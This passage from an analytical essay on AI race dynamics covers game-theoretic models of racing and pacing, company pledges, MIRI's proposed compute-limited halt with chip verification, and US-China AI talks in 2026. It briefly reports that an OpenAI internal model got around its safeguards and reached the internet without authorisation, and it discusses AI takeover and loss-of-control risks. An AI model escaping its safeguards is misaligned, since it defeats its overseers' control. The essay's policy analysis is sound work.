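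A single careful company achieves little in this model. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan calculates that this drop is 27% of what a rule for all three would achieve. He concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary pledge on speed, since each would gain by breaking it.

Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its discoveries immediately. No company could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would all slow down as much as the best common rule would require. But in practice companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Someone who wants A to stay ahead of B would see immediate publication as surrendering A's lead.

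### Why the models disagree

In Gan's model, companies race despite a 75% risk of catastrophe, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a high enough risk makes pacing possible and rules out constant racing. The results differ mainly because companies in the two models have different ways to respond when a rival speeds up.

| | Abraham and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed | A larger payoff for building AGI first | Higher profits at every moment, with no finish line | Better odds of a commercial prize |
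| Who causes the danger | Any country that races | The more capable company, once it passes the threshold | Every company |
| How rivals respond | They cannot in the basic game, but can in the repeated one | At once, unless progress is hidden | They cannot, because each sets its pace for the whole period |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that slows down can benefit when its rival slows down too, and a company that speeds up can start a race that hurts it. Companies in Gan's model have no such reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues' repeated game is an intermediate case, because a company that cheats gains an advantage for one round before its rival reacts.

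Real companies can watch each other's releases and change their plans, which supports Fudenberg and Koh. But if the whole race lasts 18 months and a company takes six months to notice a rival's sprint, a third of the race has passed before it can respond, and Gan's assumption is closer to the truth. Much also depends on whether one company can win for good, because a threat to race later won't deter a company that expects to have won by then.

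### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. As the August pauses continued, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that AI companies, unlike racing drivers, had no formal agreement to slow down.

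On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. These statements suggest the leaders see something closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals to slow down. How companies act when slowing down means giving something up is better evidence.

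OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. But after an incident like this, a company also has reasons to stop that are unrelated to its rivals, such as the risk of lawsuits or another escape.

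On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

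In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race but could make it somewhat safer. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The companies would undo part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Auditors could also help, as Fudenberg and Koh describe, by showing companies that no rival is secretly speeding up, but the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results.

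Anthropic took a more costly step in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

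This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause after an accident, but the sacrifice is modest. If capability doubles every four months, a company that stops completely for six weeks ends up about 21% less capable than it would have been. Anthropic loses less because it is continuing smaller experiments. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training it, though older models can continue that research.

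Amodei doesn't think such steps are enough. He said that only a law could make everyone comply, and proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new, much more capable models to help build their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, describes two ways he thought a law could limit speed. It could cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, which resembles Gan's common rule. Or it could forbid them to train and deploy models beyond a certain level without suitable safeguards, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's threshold. Amodei prefers the second.

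OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. The company wants a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the expense of human control. OpenAI also asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. It did not say what role the government should have or what should happen to companies that broke the rules.

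A ceiling also requires a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Two companies could disagree about whether one of them had exceeded the ceiling, the same problem that weakens threats of sabotage.

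All six companies that signed the accord are American, and Amodei's law would be an American one. Even if these companies coordinated with each other, A would still be slowing down alone unless B slowed down too.

### The objection that pacing protects incumbents

The companies that ask for slower development already have the best models, so critics suspect them of trying to keep others out. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. According to UA.News, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that suited it. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, giving critics a new argument. One of the company's lobbyists then promised changes, including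 to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. He expects business to lose influence over an issue as it becomes more important politically. That makes capture less likely, but a particular rule could still be unfair to newcomers. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves a regulator to set the threshold. A low threshold could burden start-ups and developers of open models that pose little danger.

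Slowing down may also suit the leading companies financially. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that each more powerful model costs far more than the one before, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the companies stop outspending each other. This motive would make joint restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out development costs, and if it included steeply rising ones, pacing would be attractive at a lower hazard. Nvidia, however, earns more when companies build more data centres, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia could still sign the White House accord, which does not limit speed.

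A rule can both protect incumbents and reduce danger. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Keeping newcomers out could make the race safer, but it would leave control of advanced AI with fewer people, which is dangerous for other reasons. Limiting every company's speed reduces the risk much further without reducing the number of companies.

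Under competition law, regulators could also treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Gan thinks officials could distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim an exemption would be harmless. Until the government settles the question, companies that want to slow down together may have to act separately, each hoping the others will follow.

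## Agreements, verification and shared projects

A law in A's country does not bind B, so the two need an agreement if they are to slow down together. The agreement must define what both will limit, let each side detect breaches in time to respond, ensure that neither side gains from a breach, and leave both the leader and the laggard better off than a race would.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI set out a detailed agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they also propose smaller steps towards the full agreement, beginning with confidence-building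 measures.

### What the parties would limit

A and B would struggle to agree on a ban on "dangerous AI" because they might disagree about which systems were dangerous. Scher and colleagues would instead limit the computation used to train a model, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips and how long they run. This computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

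| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits would prohibit training another model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

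A limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. The computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, developers would need a hundredth as much after just over four years. A training run small enough to need no approval could then produce a model as capable as the largest legal run produces today. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

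Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. If the restrictions slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the hundredfold saving in computation would take about 25 years. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But without restrictions, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and eventually home computers. The agreement could still fail if someone found a different approach to AI that needed little computation. Scher and colleagues think their plan would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but they are less confident about a later start.

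### Catching a breach in time

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, locate existing ones and move them to sites that inspectors can monitor. Outside those sites, nobody could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

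Existing chips would be hard to find. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a congressional hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). If inspectors found 99% of the 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the remaining 6,600 could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than two days and 10²⁶ in about six months. Scher and colleagues therefore think monitoring only new chips would not be enough. New production may soon far exceed the existing stock, but the danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, whatever their share of the total.

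A cheater could try to avoid attention by spreading its chips over many small sites. To hide 6,600 chips in clusters of 16, it would need more than 400 sites, and slow connections between them would delay training. Even if each site had only a 0.1% chance of discovery in a given month, inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that month.

Governments would use supply records, electricity data and spies to search for hidden sites. They could also carry out challenge inspections, in which one side demands to see a site it suspects. If a secret project needs *t* months to gain a decisive lead, and inspectors have a probability *p* of finding it each month, the chance that they miss it for all *t* months is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

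| Monthly chance of discovery | Missed after 6 months | Missed after 12 months | Missed after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |

Anything that slows a secret project therefore helps the inspectors. AI that could do most AI research would speed up such a project, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop before such systems exist. Once they exist, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

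Inspectors must also find the project early enough for someone to stop it. If a project takes 12 months and A needs six months to respond, only the first six months of inspection count. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month, the chance that they fail to find it in time is 53%, compared with 28% if all 12 months counted.

The formula assumes that every secret project is equally easy to find and that the chance of finding one each month is independent of earlier months. Suppose instead that inspectors have a 20% monthly chance of finding each project in one half and no chance of finding those in the other half. The average chance in the first month is still 10%, but inspectors would miss about 53% of projects after a year. Using several different detection methods therefore gives better protection than expanding a single method, because a project that hides its electricity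 use may still be unable to hide its purchases or its staff.

People who work on a secret project may reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research that they propose restricting, so governments could interview many of these people and protect whistleblowers. If a project employs 200 such people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, the chance that nobody does is about 13%, compared with about 82% if it employs 20. A project that replaced most of its researchers with AI would be much harder to expose this way.

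The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for more caution about relying on insiders to reveal violations. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned its full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. People in a police state may be too frightened to talk, and because they share that fear, their chances of talking are not independent.

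Inspectors can also suspect an honest party. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is cheating. A suspicious rise in electricity use appears in 10% of months if B is cheating and 1% if it isn't. After one such month, A should raise its estimate to about 34%. A would then have good reason to demand an inspection but poor grounds to retaliate. If the agreement gives A no right to inspect, A has to choose between ignoring the evidence and punishing a rival that is probably honest.

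### Making a breach unprofitable

Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 50 to B, a secret project that succeeds is worth 100, and one that inspectors catch in time is worth 20. B gains on average by cheating only if its chance of escaping discovery is above 37.5%. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering the project each month, a 12-month project has a 28% chance of escaping, so B has no reason to start it. A six-month project has a 53% chance, so B would gain by trying it.

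The other parties could punish cheating more severely or make the agreement more valuable to B. If B ends up with nothing when caught, the cutoff rises from 37.5% to 50%. If B also gets 60 instead of 50 from keeping the agreement, perhaps because A shares more of its technology, the cutoff rises to 60% and the six-month project is no longer worthwhile for B. The risk of losing control also discourages cheating, particularly in a secret project whose staff cannot consult outside experts.

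Under the proposal, the coalition would respond to a serious breach with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could eventually disrupt the offending project. Mutual assured AI malfunction relies on a similar threat, but here A and B would have agreed in advance on what counts as a breach and given inspectors the right to look for one. Countries outside the agreement would face controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

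A party might also break the agreement openly. North Korea expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew about the danger for years and still did not prevent the test. If B already had large data centres when it expelled the inspectors, A might have only months to respond.

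Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give A much longer. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needs for superintelligence. They would still keep the chips, because people benefit from using existing models and because governments would be more likely to sign. They are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. That willingness is hard to promise, because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and A may prefer to restart its own project.

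### Why the leader and the laggard would sign

A's advisers may object that an agreement gives up their country's lead for nothing. Suppose a race has a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. Otherwise A wins 70% of the time, and the winner gets 90 out of 100 while the loser gets 10. Racing is then worth

0.7 × (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10) ≈ 46

to A and about 24 to B. If an agreement reduces the chance of disaster to 10%, the two sides can expect 90 between them. A would refuse an equal split, because 45 is slightly less than it expects from racing. But if A gets 55 and B gets 35, both do better than they would in a race.

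This bargain depends on the race being more dangerous than the agreement. If racing had the same 10% chance of disaster as the agreement, it would be worth about 59 to A and 31 to B. That adds up to 90, the same total as under the agreement, so the two sides would have nothing to gain by signing. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could therefore reasonably reject an agreement that someone more worried would accept.

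A could get the larger share through, for example, a bigger allocation of resources in space or more votes in a joint institution. A halt might also preserve part of A's lead. Under the proposal, both A and B could keep using the models they had already trained, but B could not legally train new ones as large as A's best. B might therefore want compensation, or delay signing until it had caught up. Scher and colleagues still count the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and A would lose the chance to extend its lead.

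The agreement could give A more time before a rival catches up than A would get by slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the two countries did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow the United States and China if offered security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

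### A halt, an agency or a joint project

MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares a halt with three other scenarios. In a US national project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide. Under a light-touch approach, private companies continue developing AI with little government interference. In the last scenario, threats of sabotage keep progress slow. The agenda rates the danger of each as follows.

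| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are MIRI's judgements and are not based on numerical estimates. MIRI also seems to have rated a halt on the assumption that it holds. Suppose the risk of losing control is 5% under a successful halt and 50% in a hurried race, and there is a 30% chance that the halt collapses into such a race. The risk is then 18.5%, which is much lower than in a race but more than three times as high as under a successful halt. The table does not list adversarial maturity as a danger, though war and bad lock-in cover some of its harms. The agenda says that a halt is hard to implement and is not a complete strategy.

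Governments could prepare to halt dangerous AI development without deciding now whether to do so. The agenda suggests that they first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring they would need for a halt. A government that doubts the danger could support this as insurance. Delaying the decision could still make a halt harder, because more chips and secret sites could exist by the time governments wanted to use the switch.

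An international AI agency might offer safety research, computing power and access to approved models to countries that accept inspection. It would resemble the IAEA, founded in 1957, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The offer could appeal most to countries with no hope of winning a race, since they would get benefits they could not produce themselves.

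Sharing knowledge would be riskier between A and B. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army. A could first share its tests for dangerous behaviour and hold back its training methods, since B would learn less from the tests about how to build a stronger system. The agency would then spread the knowledge both sides need in order to recognise danger, but A would have to accept that some of it might also help B catch up.

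The IAEA is a poor model for inspecting the leading powers. The nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to open their weapons programmes to it, but an AI agency would need to inspect the two strongest developers above all. American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, so rivals can accept intrusive checks. But it is easier to count missiles than to find out what researchers have discovered.

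In a joint project, A and B would go further and build advanced AI together. If it were the only project, neither would have to cut corners to beat the other. Each could hold part of a cryptographic key so that neither could run the finished system alone. A and B would also have to agree on what the system may do, and that agreement could give them a joint authority before either reached technological maturity.

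The project could still be unsafe even if both countries took part. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to align very advanced AI. In the earlier example where the best known methods give a safety level of 0.6, a joint project with no competitors would still have a 40% risk of disaster. Scher and colleagues therefore put a global project later, and suggest that a cautious one under worldwide monitoring could be among the conditions for ending the halt.

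Joint control creates its own dangers. If B copied the system and broke the lock, the race would resume with both sides using much more capable AI. A might also fear that B's engineers had given the system a secret loyalty. Requiring both governments to approve every use could cause deadlock in an emergency. A and B would have to agree on how to handle these dangers before the project produced anything valuable enough to steal.

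### Bad regimes and a postponed contest

Governments could use the means of enforcing a halt to oppress people. Officials who can search data centres and question researchers might use the same powers against critics. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is more dangerous, because a private company could build a superintelligence that obeyed between one and ten people. To reduce the danger of abuse, they propose defining officials' powers narrowly, making the use of those powers transparent and sharing control among several countries.

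That comparison is strongest if someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If such systems are far away, people would give up some freedom now to avoid a distant danger. But a halt would also delay machine soldiers and police, so a dictator in B might be safer from A's interference, though more vulnerable to his own people.

Countries other than the United States and China have a different complaint, which is that those two would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who has power over AI and would let the council act quickly. The council could admit other countries, but many would have to obey rules they had little part in writing.

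An agreement might also only postpone the contest between A and B. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how they use it. Suppose that in each year of a halt they have a 10% chance of reaching a lasting settlement and a 5% chance of seeing the agreement collapse, and that otherwise the halt continues. They then have a two-in-three chance of settling before the agreement collapses. If the chance of a settlement is only 1% a year, the chance of settling before a collapse falls to one in six, and a better agreement on chips would do little to prevent adversarial maturity.

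Scher and colleagues would not lift the restrictions until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Governments could add other conditions, including progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and conflicts between states. A and B could therefore use the halt to negotiate over territory, threats and resources in space, and make a settlement one of the conditions for resuming development. This would prolong the halt, and a government that expected it never to end might start cheating.

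Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement may fail before it has achieved its purpose. If A's leaders suspected a secret project but could not find it, they would have to choose between letting it continue and restarting their own. A shorter pause might avoid this, and Scher and colleagues think even five years could reduce the risk substantially. They would still prepare for a much longer pause because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

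### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the meeting.

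After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which was almost identical but promised an exchange "by November" and used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

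A channel for discussing incidents could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. If AI agents from country A broke into country B's power grid without A's permission, A could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who points out that much depends on who answers and what counts as an incident. An incident could mean a stolen model, a computer break-in or a market crash. A would also need some way to prove its explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too.

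On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would not by themselves slow AI development in either country, but they could make a later agreement easier by giving both governments the same way to recognise a dangerous system.

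Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not conduct major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

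This understanding has little to enforce it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. A commander who approves hundreds of machine recommendations without reading them might technically comply. The understanding may still be useful if it leads military officials to discuss such cases.

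The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next formal US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Competition over chips continued throughout these talks. The United States tightened its export controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain". As A News reported, Alibaba was training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, while DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. Export controls may help A keep its lead, but they also encourage B to build a separate chip industry. The records of Nvidia and its suppliers could then be less useful to inspectors, who would also need access to Chinese factories.

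A treaty on the scale Scher and colleagues propose looks remote. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported, although he also says the technology needs watching. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building. An incident channel and shared testing methods would both count as such measures. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

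## How strategy before advanced AI changes the odds

When advanced AI arrives, A and B's earlier choices will still affect how far apart they are, what their AI systems do, how much they trust each other, whether anyone can inspect both of them, and who commands the leading project. A strategy can therefore make a hostile future more or less likely even if it produces neither a dominant power nor a lasting treaty.

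### What carries over

Whether racing leaves A further ahead depends on how B responds. A may reach advanced AI alone if B doesn't respond, but if B speeds up too, both may get there within months of each other. An agreement could preserve some of A's lead, but if it gave B years to catch up and then collapsed, the two would be nearly equal as they approached maturity.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) warns that an arms race could affect the values developers give their AI, as well as the risks they take. One proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, would have an advanced AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In a cold war, one country's officials might leave the rival country's people out of the group whose wishes count. The essay suggests that coherent extrapolated volition might correct this,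 since Americans who had reflected for long enough would presumably come to care about Chinese people. A cruder system that followed voters' current wishes would be less likely to correct it.

A's AI may also keep skills and habits from the race. If A has spent years training systems to break into B's networks and call B's bluffs, it may have to rely on those systems or their successors to negotiate. And if A wants B to be able to check the AI's promises, engineers may have to design for that from the beginning.

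Trust matters both during the race and afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, they would have no reason to race. Each broken promise or stolen model before advanced AI gives the other side a reason to doubt offers made later, when far more is at stake.

Long after an AI agreement ends, inspectors who spent ten years checking data centres under it could help to check a ban on threats or a division of space. But the record of arms control is discouraging. The same essay quotes Ted Greenwood, who in 1986 found no agreement that had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build. The essay still treats the bans on chemical and biological weapons as useful precedents, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological one.

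Control of the leading project may be the hardest of these things to change. A small board that controls A's AI during a race may still control it when the AI is mature and nobody can remove the board. If A and B share control from the start, each has some way to resist a takeover by the other.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if the country cares little about anyone else. At first they grant most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that rivals are racing or soon will be.

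Even then, they argue, A faces at least five kinds of catastrophe. Misaligned AI could take over, someone could misuse an obedient AI, or a rival could start a preventive war. Rapid change could also cause one disruption after another until society collapsed. Or people could gradually hand power to AI systems, because anyone who refused would lose out to competitors. If each danger had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. If racing doubled each chance to 10%, that figure would rise to about 41%. Solving alignment would then lower it only to about 34%, because the other four dangers would remain.

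Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that racing leaves enough room for safety research. They borrow a picture from the writer Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their AI is no more capable than the systems they know how to handle. Tests can show that a system has passed this limit, but the warning helps only if developers can stop. Faster progress also gives safety researchers less time with each generation of AI. New laws and political agreements take time too, and faster AI progress may do little to speed them up.

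Next they question whether a lead would be decisive. A might defeat a rival whose AI is 15 generations behind, but not one whose AI is only one generation behind. They summarise the argument in four versions of a game, which the table shows from A's side.

| | Supporters' view | After adding the dangers | After doubting a decisive lead | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
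| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of these payoffs matters, and the argument depends mostly on the last step. In the third version, A does equally well either way if B holds back and does better by racing if B races, so A has no reason to hold back unless it is certain that B will. The fourth version is a stag hunt. If its numbers are taken literally, holding back is the better choice whenever A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will do the same. Someone who expects little from cooperation could accept all the earlier steps and still race.

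The game may overstate the case for racing. If a lead is less decisive than supporters of racing think, letting B race alone is also less harmful, so the value in the bottom row should be higher. If it rose to 1 in the fourth version, A would do at least as well by holding back, whatever B did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what one country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think the rival's choice depends partly on what the first country does. In 2025, they saw too little government investment and too much open publication of models to call the competition a race. A country that acts as though a race has begun may therefore cause one by leading its rival to race.

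The two also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall in 2026, so the second paper is not independent support for the first. The triple risk is that the United States loses the race, the race leads to war, or people lose control of AI. The paper adds that because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A nuclear power that is falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

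On the third risk, Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. If each programme had an independent 1% chance of releasing an uncontrollable superintelligence, the chance of at least one release would be about 50%. Most programmes would lack the computing power, but a race could encourage governments to supply it.

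Like the earlier paper, this one doubts that China is racing for superintelligence. Even if China isn't racing, that is only limited reassurance about adversarial maturity, because B could reach the limits of technology at its own pace and still be hostile when it got there.

### The strongest reply for racing

Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead gives A time to deal with the danger of losing control. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan also needs China not to attack, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a conflict without causing unbearable damage. The plan also needs an American government that cares enough about safety to use its lead to work on it, and they see little sign of one. An American monopoly could also give someone inside the United States the means to become a dictator.

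A more modest argument for racing avoids some of these objections. Chip monitoring becomes less useful as algorithms improve, so an agreement that relies on it might collapse just when many groups were close to superintelligence and no careful group was ahead. A could reasonably prefer to reach superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to go slowly at the end. It would then need to use its AI only to build defences and protect itself from careless developers, not to conquer B.

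Safety researchers may also need capable AI, both to study and to help with their work, so a pause would delay some of their progress too. A pause works only while nobody else overtakes the leader, and a large lead can ensure that without B's consent. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies should stay ahead in AI, and that the countries in front can shape the rules for it. It thinks democracies' main task is to avoid wasting the advantage they already have.

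The case for racing depends on A getting a long lead and using it to work on safety. It is weakest if B keeps pace, since A then takes the risks of a race and gains no time. An agreement, even a temporary one, would also give researchers years to learn how to make advanced AI safe, which counts against racing. But if an agreement is likely to fail early, and A's government would accept checks on its own power, racing could be the better choice.

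### Comparing the two strategies

Each side's case combines several probabilities, and one calculation can show how they interact. Every number in it is invented.

If A races, let the chance of catastrophe be 30%, which covers both war and loss of control. If the world avoids catastrophe, there is a 40% chance that one power gains lasting dominance and, if it does, a 50% chance that it uses its dominance well. If nobody dominates, A and B have a 30% chance of settling their disputes. The chance of a good outcome is then

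0.7 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 27%.

If A cooperates, let the chance of catastrophe be 15%. If the world avoids it, there is a 40% chance that the agreement lasts and ends well. If the agreement fails, A and B have a 25% chance of settling their disputes anyway, slightly lower than after a race because each may blame the other for the failure. The chance of a good outcome is

0.85 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 47%.

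| Outcome (all figures invented) | Racing | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 27% | 47% |
| Adversarial maturity | 29% | 38% |
| Bad domination | 14% | 0% |
| Catastrophe | 30% | 15% |

Cooperation leads to many more good outcomes, but also to more adversarial maturity, the outcome A set out to prevent. Adversarial maturity increases mostly because catastrophe is less likely, so A and B more often survive to become mature enemies. The rest of the increase comes from failed agreements, after which no dominant power ends their rivalry.

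A's best choice therefore depends on its aim. With the other inputs unchanged, cooperation makes a good outcome more likely than racing does if the agreement has more than about an 8% chance of lasting. It makes adversarial maturity less likely only if that chance is above about 54%. Between those figures, A would race if it wanted only to avoid adversarial maturity. Human extinction would also count as a success under that aim, since it leaves no hostile powers.

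Earlier conduct could change these results by making a later settlement more or less likely. If inspectors and regular talks survived a failed agreement and raised the chance of a settlement from 25% to more than about 42%, cooperation would lead to adversarial maturity less often than racing. If a bitter race cut the chance of a settlement from 30% to 10%, the chance of adversarial maturity after racing would rise from 29% to 38%, about the same as under cooperation.

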